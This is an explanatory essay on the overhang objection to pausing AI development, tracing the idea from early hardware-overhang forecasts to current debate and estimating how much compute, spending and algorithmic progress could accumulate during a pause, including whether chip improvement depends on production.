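# The overhang objection to pausing AI and other technologies

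## What the overhang objection claims

The overhang objection is an argument against pausing AI development. Suppose governments impose a five-year ban on large training runs, the long computations used to build AI models from data. Chipmakers carry on as before, and so do researchers looking for better training methods. When the ban ends, developers have far more and better chips than when it began, and they can use them all at once. Opponents of a pause fear that AI would then make five years' worth of progress in a few months, too fast for anyone to notice and correct problems. If they are right, the ban could be worse than no ban.

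AI progress depends on compute, algorithms, money and skilled people. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and analysts measure it in arithmetic operations or chips. Developers can get more of it by spending more or by waiting for price-performance (compute per dollar) to improve. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. The ban in the example is a training-compute cap, which directly limits only the compute in any one training run and does not restrict chip production or research.

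An overhang is the gap between what developers are doing and what they could quickly do with existing inputs if someone lifted a restraint. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If the largest legal run uses a hundredth of the compute that a leading developer could muster at short notice, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. The chips need not sit in a warehouse meanwhile. They can run existing models or thousands of small training jobs, so long as their owners could redirect them. (The "product overhang" that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described to Reed (2026) is something else: abilities of existing models that people have not yet learned to use.)

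### Idle hardware

Most people who wrote about overhangs in the early 2010s were not thinking about a ban. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined an argument by several prominent forecasters that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. They expected computers with the processing power of a human brain to be cheap within a few decades, and the software for human-level AI to follow within about two decades more. (A "singularity" here is a runaway improvement in AI that starts once machines can do the improving.) The paper considered what would happen if the software turned out to be the hard part.

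Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, considered whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck to human-level AI. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI on roughly the biggest machine they can afford, which leaves little spare capacity to run copies. If software is the bottleneck, chips keep improving past the point of need while researchers look for the missing insight. Once somebody finds it, they can immediately run the new AI in many copies, or faster, or in a bigger version. Sandberg called the surplus computing power a "hardware overhang" and concluded that an early singularity, limited by hardware, would at first go only as fast as hardware improves, while a late one would be very sharp.

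Sandberg also considered two responses to an overhang. Researchers could try to develop the software sooner, which Sandberg presumed to be very hard. Or society could prepare for a late breakthrough, with "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Sandberg doubted that anyone would want to slow it. At this stage, the idea of an overhang was as much a reason for restraint as a reason against it, depending on whether hardware or software was being restrained.

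Others took up the image. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who warned that the hardware surplus grows every year the algorithm stays unsolved, so the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an essay in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes AIs spreading across cheap machines until they outnumber people. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* listed a hardware overhang among the reasons to expect a fast takeoff. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it; it is fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years.) AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines this older sense most clearly, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems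 already exists by the time someone develops the software.

Sceptics had a good answer to this version, which was that a developer with a promising system would already be running it on the largest machine available. One participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, thought developers had probably used up the overhang already, and added that this could only happen once. That answer doesn't apply under a ban, because the law forbids large runs and developers have to leave the capacity unused, however well they understand its value. In this respect, the objection to a pause is stronger than the forecast it came from.

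### From a forecast to an objection

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the idea part of company strategy in a February 2023 post about AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, and that the safest combination of timing and speed is for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. One reason, in a passage that *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces, was that an early arrival makes more likely "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". In the same post, he wrote that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. That would be a mild cap on training compute, which is in some tension with his point about overhang.

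Readers asked what the phrase meant. One pointed out that if AGI came soon, developers would still have plenty of room to scale up, which sounds like a large overhang, not a small one. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, chips would have improved so much that a small cluster, or even a laptop, could run a system that today needs an enormous machine. The exchange led to a distinction between two ways AGI might take ten years. People might work on it for the whole ten years, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Stopping opens a gap, whereas people who keep working use the chips as they come, so no gap opens unless they lack an insight of the kind that worried Shulman and Sandberg. Altman's remark concerned early and late arrival in general, so it is not by itself an argument against a pause. To use it as one, a critic must also assume that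 the delay comes from a restraint that later ends.

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that the price-performance of hardware would keep improving at something like its recent rate during a pause. The leading pause proposals did not cover hardware research, and Belrose thought governments were unlikely to include it because so many other industries use the same chips. If governments then lifted the pause suddenly, developers would receive the whole improvement at once. Belrose granted that a slow phase-out would shrink the jump but doubted that governments would manage one. Even under a careful phase-out, Belrose argued, the compute that developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause.

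In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, Garrison Lovely accused Altman of contradicting his own overhang argument. Lovely argued that if scarce compute keeps a takeoff slow, making many more chips would both hasten AGI and speed up the takeoff, without helping anyone learn how to make the systems safe. A commenter on the 2023 post wondered whether the overhang remark had been a rationalisation all along.

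Defenders of the chip plan replied that an overhang consists of capacity that AI developers could use but don't, so new chips that go straight into AI data centres don't add to one. They argued that developers who scale up step by step find the faults of weaker systems before building stronger ones. By the definition given above, the defenders are right that chips in constant use on the largest runs create no overhang. But the plan still conflicts with Altman's original argument, which was that sooner is safer because compute is still scarce. The plan was to end that scarcity. More chip factories would also mean a larger stock of chips to release after a later pause, if the pause left the factories running.

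The objection is still in use. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) often favours a short pause late in development, but it also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. In one of them, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and ending it releases "a massive compute and/or algorithm overhang". Bostrom expects the resulting burst to be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to learn from living with weaker AI. In an extreme variant, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models, at which point nobody can govern them. This variant is a worry about enforcement, and it applies even if no government ever repeals the ban.

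### The five premises

Written out in full, the case against a pause needs all of these:

1. A policy holds back one input to AI, such as the compute in large training runs.
2. The other inputs keep growing while the policy is in force.
3. The restraint ends suddenly.
4. Developers can put the accumulated inputs to use quickly.
5. The faster climb that follows adds more danger than the delay removes.

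Premises 1 to 4 yield a jump. They do not yet tell anyone whether to pause, and that is the work of premise 5.

A thought experiment from the dispute over Altman's chips shows why the objection needs both premise 1 and premise 2. Suppose that everyone on Earth hibernates for twenty years and then resumes where they left off. AGI arrives twenty years later, but the takeoff is exactly as fast as it would have been, because a delay creates an overhang only if it holds back one input while others advance. Stein-Perlman therefore calls it far too strong to object to every slowing of AI on these grounds. A policy that makes compute more expensive or slows the spread of research ideas does not build up anything for later use.

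Premise 2 can also fail even if no rule restricts the other inputs. AI developers are big customers of the chipmakers, and a ban on large training runs may reduce their orders. Economists call an input endogenous when its growth depends on demand like this. Stein-Perlman lists several such feedback loops: AI products bring in revenue that pays for the next round of spending, impressive models attract investors and researchers, and AI tools speed up research. To the extent that a pause weakens these loops, it creates a smaller overhang.

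Whether premise 3 holds depends largely on the kind of halt. People expect a pause to end, on a date or once some condition is met, while a moratorium stays in force until someone decides to lift it. If a cap is stable and nobody can evade it, an overhang of any size does no harm, because developers never get to close the gap. Evasion also ends the halt, but only for the evader, whose rivals are still bound by the rule. A cap that rises a little every year never frees developers all at once.

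Premise 5 compares two paths, which get unequal attention. Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is to have two years' worth of progress over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once. Most people who worry about AI would prefer the smoother path, other things equal, since they value time most when powerful but still manageable systems are there to study. But the second path also gives researchers and governments two years to prepare. Someone who objects to a pause has to hold that those years are worth less than smoother progress, and describing how bad the jump would be does not establish that.

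### Catch-up and resume

Stein-Perlman sets out two simplified models of how far progress would jump after a pause. In the catch-up model, progress follows an underlying curve, and after a pause developers jump to the point they would have reached without it. In the resume model, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so everything is delayed by the length of the pause.

An example with invented round numbers illustrates the difference. The largest training run has size 1 when a five-year ban starts, and without the ban that size would grow tenfold every two and a half years. The "halfway" column assumes that developers recover half of the lost ground, counted in orders of magnitude.

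| Year | No ban | Catch-up | Halfway | Resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, just before the ban ends | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, soon after it ends | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Let *g* be the normal growth in orders of magnitude per year, *T* the length of the ban in years, and *c* the share of lost growth that developers recover immediately. The jump is *c* × *g* × *T* orders of magnitude, and the remaining delay is (1 − *c*) × *T* years. If *g* is 0.4, *T* is 5 and *c* is one half, the jump is tenfold and the remaining delay is two and a half years, as in the table.

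The more lasting delay the ban causes, the smaller the jump when it ends. A critic who expects full catch-up can say that the ban caused no lasting delay, but a critic who thinks it set AI back by years has to accept a smaller jump. A supporter who counts all five years as gained is assuming that *c* is zero.

The strength of the objection also depends on where the danger starts. Suppose it starts at runs of size 10. Developers reach that size in year 2.5 without a ban, and in year 5 with a ban and full catch-up. The ban delays the danger by two and a half years, but developers then jump past the threshold to 100. Now suppose the danger starts at 1,000. Developers reach that size in year 7.5 with or without the ban, and by then they are growing at the ordinary rate again, but they have less experience with the systems in between because of the ban. The objection is strongest when the dangerous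 range lies within the sizes that developers would jump over.

Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the resume and catch-up models but does not claim to know where. Pure catch-up is wrong because developers learn from each run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a team that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a system would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with a run of the same size. If it would have been only a little weaker, progress comes mostly from compute, and a developer who suddenly gets a hundred times more of it can advance quickly. If it would have been much weaker, more chips alone will not bring developers back to the curve, and the size of the jump depends on what researchers learned while the cap was in force. The answer also matters to a single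 company, because a leader that pauses alone gives up its lead under the resume model and keeps most of it under the catch-up model.

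## How large an overhang a pause could build up

The five-year example used a single growth rate for the largest training run. In practice, developers reach bigger and better runs through cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, and a pause may slow each of these by a different amount. An estimate therefore has to go input by input:

*O* = *T* × (*s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + *s*₃*g*₃ + …)

*O* is the overhang in orders of magnitude, and *T* is the length of the pause in years. For each input, *g* is its normal growth in orders of magnitude per year, and *s* is the share of that growth that continues during the pause, from 0 (the pause stops it) to 1 (the pause makes no difference). An input that doubles every year has a *g* of 0.30, because 10 to the power 0.30 is about 2. Expressed as a multiplier, the overhang is 10 to the power *O*.

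Researchers combine progress in chips and algorithms by measuring both in effective compute. If better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with a third of the compute, a training run of any given size counts as three times as much effective compute. In the formula, *c*, the share of lost growth that developers recover immediately, can't be higher than the average of the *s* values weighted by each input's *g*, because developers can't recover growth that never happened.

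### A first pass at three years

At growth rates from a few years ago, a three-year pause could build up an overhang of about 416x, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. This is the product of three factors. Price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, which comes to 2.3x in three years. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which comes to four and a half halvings in three years, or about 23x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate next to two later ones that nearly agree with it. Spending contributes a factor of 8 if it doubles every year.

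This assumes that a pause doesn't slow the growth of any input. If only half of each growth rate survives, *O* falls by half and the multiplier falls to its square root, about 20x. So a critic who says 416x and a supporter who says 20x may agree about every measured growth rate and disagree only about *s*.

The shares can differ. If only spending stops growing, the result is 52x. If only algorithms stop improving, it is 18x. The shares also depend on each other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of that length. This holds only if algorithmic progress slows along with compute. A cap on single training runs could slow algorithmic progress less, because developers would still have plenty of chips for smaller experiments.

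### Current rates

Two of the rates in the first pass are now too low, and the third may be. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that price-performance has grown 1.49x a year since 2023 and that the cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5x a year. Company accounts also suggest faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that total compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

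Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to pin down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* arrives at about 3.5x. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), get about 3x, though they work from the falling price of running models, which isn't quite the same thing as the compute needed to train them. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match a level of performance that someone has already reached. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

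| Input | Growth per year | *g* | Growth in three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49x | 0.17 | 3.3x |
| Spending on the largest training runs | 3.5x | 0.54 | 43x |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 0.40 | 16x |
| Computing power of the total chip stock | 3.3x | 0.52 | 36x |
| Algorithmic efficiency, cautious estimate | 3x | 0.48 | 27x |
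| Algorithmic efficiency, Epoch AI's best guess | 10x | 1.00 | 1,000x |

The rate for the total stock comes from Epoch AI's *AI chip production* and covers the period since 2022.

Multiplying all of these rates together would count some growth more than once, because several rows overlap. For example, compute is spending times price-performance. The growth rates of those two multiply to 5.2x a year, close to the 5x a year that Epoch AI measured directly for compute in frontier training runs.

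The growth of the chip stock already includes better price-performance, because the stock grows both when buyers spend more and when each dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7x growth by the 1.49x annual improvement in price-performance gives about 2.5x, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing each year. Multiplying the stock's 36x growth by another 3.3x for better chips, to get 119x, would count the better chips twice.

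That leaves two legitimate ways to count three years of compute. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in price-performance gives 142x. Using growth in the chip stock gives 36x, or about 16x if that growth slows to match the current growth in sales. The higher figure depends on the largest runs continuing to take up a growing share of the world's chips. That share can still grow, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. But if the top two developers have a fifth of the world's AI compute and grow it 4x a year while the total stock grows 3x, they will have about 80% of it within five years. So 142x is a plausible upper figure for a three-year pause, but the same growth rate would be far too high for a ten-year one.

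The three-year total is about 3,800x with the cautious rate for algorithms and about 142,000x with Epoch AI's best guess. Most of the uncertainty comes from this rate. The ends of Epoch AI's 80% interval give totals of about 1,100x and 18,000,000x. A range that wide isn't much use as a forecast, and anyone who quotes a single figure from it should state the rate they assumed for algorithms.

### Which part of the total arrives suddenly

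The larger totals may also overstate the overhang. Under a training-compute cap, developers can use a better algorithm in their next legal run, so AI improves while the cap is in force and those gains don't add to the overhang. The exceptions are improvements that help only in runs larger than the cap allows.

For a pause that only caps training compute, the sudden part of the growth is therefore closer to the compute terms alone. Those come to 18x instead of 416x in the first pass, and between 16x and 142x at current rates. The bigger totals are how much effective compute could grow from the start of the pause until soon after its end, and some of that growth would be as gradual as it is today.

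If a rule limited what models can do, developers couldn't use better algorithms to go past the limit, so any algorithmic progress they made would pile up along with the chips. The campaign group PauseAI proposes such a rule in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*. It would cover any large general model that its developer expects to be more capable than GPT-4, even if the model falls below the group's limits on size and compute. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* treats software efficiency as the largest overhang and the one that developers use up fastest. That ranking is reasonable for a limit on capabilities, but much less so for a cap that lets developers apply what they learn.

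### Why published estimates differ

Belrose's estimate, which PauseAI's page quotes, covers hardware alone. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, AI systems would get at least 16x faster in ten years and 256x faster in twenty. In the formula, hardware is the only input, with *s* equal to 1. If price-performance instead grows at its current rate of 1.49x a year, the figures rise to about 54x and 2,900x.

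But the current rate rests on only three years of data. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% growth a year, or 22x to 159x over ten years. It also shows that the growth comes in spurts. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For a short pause, the timing of the next chip generation could matter more than the average growth rate.

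A commenter on an online forum estimated a much larger jump, of about 32,000x, from a three-year pause. The commenter judged one Nvidia graphics card to be four times better than its predecessor at running models, and assumed three more improvements of that size in three years, which would give 64x as much compute for the same money. The commenter also argued that better algorithms would multiply this by at least another 64x, because algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, and that spending would double each year, multiplying the total by 8x.

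The weak point in the commenter's estimate is the first 64x, because a chip that is four times as good usually costs more. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300 with the P100, which went on sale in 2016. The newer chip delivers about 200 times the performance at about 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That improvement took most of a decade. Replacing 64x with 3.3x lowers the commenter's total to about 1,700x.

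The following table compares the estimates for a three-year pause. The last column shows what the estimates would be if each growth rate were halved.

| Estimate | Price-performance | Spending | Algorithms | Total | Half survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belrose's hardware rate | 2.3x | not counted | not counted | 2.3x | 1.5x |
| First pass | 2.3x | 8x | 23x | 416x | 20x |
| Forum commenter | 64x | 8x | 64x | 32,800x | 181x |
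| Current rates, cautious on algorithms | 3.3x | 43x | 27x | 3,800x | 62x |
| Current rates, Epoch AI's best guess | 3.3x | 43x | 1,000x | 142,000x | 377x |

Disagreement about measurements can't fully explain the gap between Belrose's estimate and the commenter's, because Belrose counts one input and the commenter counts three. They also differ on chips, which improve 4x a year in the commenter's estimate and about 1.3x in Belrose's. The commenter's total no longer looks extreme, since Epoch AI's best guess now gives a larger one. The commenter's estimate was far too high for chips but too low for spending, and perhaps for algorithms as well. For compute alone, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* projects growth of about 100x in roughly three years under one proposed US-China deal, close to the 142x that current rates give.

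### From a multiplier to a speed

Research speeds up by less than compute grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause by two rival countries during which compute doubles every six months. After two years, each country has 16 times as much compute as at the start. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the extra compute makes a country's own research four times as fast.

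The model then estimates how long a country that starts six months behind would need to reach the frozen frontier if it secretly broke the agreement. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years, when it would have 16 times the compute. The gain is this small partly because the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress by picking up what the leader already knows, which extra compute doesn't speed up. A country that has to do all the research itself would gain more. Gan's inputs are assumptions and other people's judgments, so the exact months are not very reliable. The assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute matters more, because it means a hundredfold compute overhang makes research ten times as fast.

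Developers could also use the extra compute for safety research instead of faster progress. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer that starts a year late has four times the compute it would have had on time. It can follow the original path, month for month, by using an eighth of its compute for research on stronger models instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. This requires a developer or regulator willing to keep to the old pace when faster progress is possible, and competition makes that hard.

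### What keeps growing under different restraints

All the figures so far are for restraints that leave chips, money and algorithms free to grow. Other restraints set some of the *s* values close to zero.

| Restraint | Price-performance | Chip stock | Algorithms | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-compute cap | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keep improving, with no tests above the cap | Keeps growing if existing models sell |
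| Ban on frontier research | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Slow sharply | Grows more slowly |
| Limit on chip production | Designs improve, but scarcity may raise prices | Slows or stops | Keep improving | Can grow, but buys fewer chips |
| Halt by one country | Keeps growing | Keeps growing, mostly elsewhere | Keep improving elsewhere | Moves elsewhere |

Even if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, they may not improve at the old rate. It is unclear how much chip progress would continue if AI developers ordered fewer chips, or how far algorithms could improve without larger training runs.

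A ban on frontier research would target the input with the largest and least certain growth rate. A perfectly effective ban would cut the three-year total at current rates from 142,000x, on Epoch AI's best guess, to 142x, but it would be hard to enforce. PauseAI supports pausing relevant improvements in both chips and algorithms, which answers Belrose's complaint that pause proposals leave out hardware. It concedes, however, that regulators can trace hardware more easily than software.

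A limit on chip production builds up a much smaller overhang. Developers use better algorithms on the chips they already have, so those gains don't accumulate. Money does accumulate, but developers can't turn it into computing power quickly. Even with chips on hand, a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Of the four restraints, this one leaves developers the least to release suddenly, though a government would lose some of that advantage if it let chipmakers keep building factories while limiting their output.

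When only one country halts, developers elsewhere keep advancing the frontier, so the overhang builds up only for the developers in the country that stopped. When they resume, they can buy newer chips and copy whatever foreign developers have made public. They may advance very quickly, but mostly by repeating progress that others have already made. How far other countries get during the halt depends on how much they were learning from the country that stopped. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts, because its progress slows as there is less left to copy. The leader therefore loses its lead only if it halts for longer than that.

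## Whether chips keep improving when AI training is held back

Belrose's estimate and the other hardware figures above assume that chips keep getting cheaper at the old rate during a pause. That progress depends on funding for research and factories, and AI customers now provide most of the money, at least at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. A pause could reduce that funding and slow the progress, so the size of the overhang depends partly on how close *s* for price-performance stays to 1 in the overhang formula.

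### Time or production

Economists speak of learning-by-doing when producers become more efficient through the work of producing. The economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on this idea in 1962. The cost pattern behind it was already familiar by then, because in 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. This is Wright's law:

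*C* = *C*₀ × *Z*⁻ᵇ

*C* is the cost of one unit, *C*₀ is that cost at the start, and *Z* is cumulative output as a multiple of its starting value. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the cost falls by the same percentage each time, called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 20%, *b* is about 0.32.

Suppose cumulative output would normally grow tenfold over some period. That is about 3.3 doublings, so at a 20% learning rate the unit cost falls by about 52%. If a pause holds the growth of cumulative output to threefold, the cost falls by about 30%. A dollar then buys 1.4 times as many chips as at the start, instead of 2.1 times.

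Moore's law in its general form ties cost to the calendar:

*C* = *C*₀ × e⁻ʳᵗ

Here *t* is time in years and *r* is the rate at which cost falls. (Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip.) The formula doesn't include output, so the cost would fall by 52% over the same period no matter how few chips anyone made. A pause therefore can't slow hardware progress if Moore's law is the right causal account, but if Wright's law is right, a pause slows progress to the extent that it slows production.

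### Why ordinary data can't separate the two

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to a technology's data up to a past year, then checked its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was almost as good. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similarly small advantage for Wright's law, and in the vast majority of cases the two laws erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

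Devendra Sahal had already explained why this might happen. If cumulative output *Z* grows exponentially at a rate *m*, then time *t* can be calculated from *Z*, and substituting that expression for *t* in Moore's law gives Wright's law with *b* = *r*/*m*. Nagy and colleagues found that output did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of *b* were close to *r*/*m*.

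AI chips fit the pattern too. Their price-performance has been growing by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year and the total chip stock by 0.52. Very few of these chips are old enough to have gone out of use, so the stock is a reasonable proxy for cumulative output. Dividing 0.17 by 0.52 gives a *b* of about a third, or a learning rate of about 20%, the same as in the example above. This doesn't prove that AI chips obey Wright's law, because a steady improvement of 1.49x a year unrelated to production would give the same number.

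Lower prices can also cause higher output. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how misleading this can be. In one example, a product's cost falls by about 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production. Demand would grow by about 20% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds another 1% to sales, so output grows by about 30% a year. Plotting cost against cumulative output would then give a *b* of one third, or an apparent learning rate of about 20%, even though producers learn nothing from producing.

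It matters which law is right because a pause would break the link between output and time. The forecasting contests are of little help with this case. Nagy and colleagues remark that yearly output rarely fell much for any technology in their database. They also tried a formula that combined the two laws, but it forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Telling the laws apart requires an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost.

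### Production in the Second World War

American arms production in the Second World War came close to being a natural experiment. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, and price mattered much less to them than to ordinary buyers. Price was among the criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 it was not among the three official criteria, the first of which was speed of delivery. Output rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative output no longer grew at a steady rate over time.

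Ford's M-20 armoured car illustrates the method. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 cars a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling more or less continuously. Workers were still gaining experience as output fell, but time was also passing, so one product can't show which of the two reduced the hours. Lafond and colleagues assembled three large datasets and estimated the effects of time and experience together. The last column of this table converts their estimates into learning rates.

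| Data | Measure of cost | Share of the fall that came with time | Learning rate after allowing for time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 152 monthly series, mostly aircraft | Hours of labour per unit | 33% | 14% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost early and late in the war | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | Price index | 54% | 7% |

Leaving time out of the labour data gave the familiar learning rate of about 20%. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), repeats the overall conclusion that time and experience mattered about equally. Critics of a pause therefore can't assume that chips will improve at the old rate regardless of production, nor can supporters assume that improvement will stop if production does.

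The estimate is rough. The contract-price result is the most fragile, because the effect of experience disappears when each branch of the department has its own time trend. Products also differed a great deal, and some historians of the period doubt that experience did much. Kazuhiro Mishina studied Boeing's Seattle plant in detail and found that productivity stopped rising when the plant scaled down production of B-17 bombers, which is hard to explain if the gains depend on cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern across their wider data.

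A bigger difficulty in applying the result to chips is that war plants mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, while AI chips improve mainly through new designs. Boeing, for example, settled the basic design of the B-17 after building 134 of an eventual 6,981. Practice with an old chip design may not help much with the next. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study of memory chips by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, which found that experience carried over between generations for only two of the seven types studied. The wartime data also don't include research spending on individual products, so they can't show what happens when a producer keeps its factories running but cuts research. An even split between time and production is still a better starting point than either extreme, but applying it to AI chips relies on an analogy with wartime manufacturing.

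### How much chip demand depends on training

A pause can lower chip production only if it reduces orders. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that it would. AI is a major market for GPUs (the graphics processors that Nvidia sells) and the only market for TPUs (Google's own AI chips), so restricting AI should slow progress in both. The post contrasts this with very fast cars, which make up practically none of the market for jet engines, so banning them would not affect engine research. A commenter on the post disagrees and expects that compute "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI".

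Nvidia's accounts seem to support the first view. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or about 93%, came from data centres. Everything else, including chips for video games, brought in $8.2 billion, so the old reply that Nvidia is mainly a games company is no longer true.

But 93% is the share that goes into data centres, and most data-centre chips are not training frontier models. The five best-supplied frontier developers use less than half of AI compute. Epoch AI thinks the rest probably goes to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models (those whose trained weights are published for anyone to use), and to other systems, such as those that choose posts for social media feeds.

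Even frontier developers use much of their compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). R&D had a larger share in 2024.

Most research compute doesn't go into the big training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind OpenAI's released models took about 10% of its research compute spending in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

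Combining these estimates gives a rough division of the world's AI compute, assuming that OpenAI's even split holds for all five leading developers and that together they use a full half of the total.

| Use | Rough share of the world's AI compute |
| --- | --- |
| Final training runs at the five developers | 2% to 6% |
| Their other research and development | 19% to 23% |
| Serving their users | 25% |
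| Everyone else | 50% |

The first row mixes different years and treats spending as compute. Final training runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat higher than the estimate. But even twice the estimate would be a small part of demand. A cap on training compute would directly affect only the largest runs in the first row. A ban on all frontier research would affect about a quarter of AI compute. To affect half, a government would also have to stop the leading developers from serving their existing models, which few pause proposals ask for.

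Developers would also find other uses for chips that a cap took away from training. Demand for existing models exceeded supply in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year. When buyers are already waiting for chips, losing 5% of orders shortens the wait without reducing production. The shortage may not last, but use of existing models is still growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to November 2026, compared with 2.6x for compute capacity as a whole.

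This calculation counts what chips do today, but companies order them for what they expect to do with them in a few years. Part of the money comes from investors who are betting on much better models, and a training cap might persuade them to wait. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, which already uses up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Spending at that level is easy to cut. A cap could therefore reduce orders by far more than 6%, but only by changing expectations, and nobody has a good measurement of how much it would change them.

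### Whether chipmakers would cut back

There are two reasons to think a pause would slow improvements in chips if chip orders fell a long way. Chip designers would have less money for research and less to gain from it, and manufacturers would put off building factories.

Nvidia's research funding looks safe. The company spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses in the quarter, including sales and administration as well as research. It kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products. At that margin, $12.3 billion of revenue would cover those expenses, so sales could fall by almost 90% before Nvidia had to cut research or run at a loss. If sales halved, they would return to about their level of a year earlier, when Nvidia was not short of research money.

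At the same margin, the $8.2 billion of revenue from games and other business outside data centres would leave Nvidia about $6.1 billion. That wouldn't cover its current operating expenses, but it would cover the $5.8 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. The margin on games may well be lower. Still, the reply that gaming would sustain chip research is stronger than gaming's small share of revenue suggests, at least as a claim about what Nvidia could afford. Nvidia might not choose to spend as much on developing AI chips if fewer customers wanted them.

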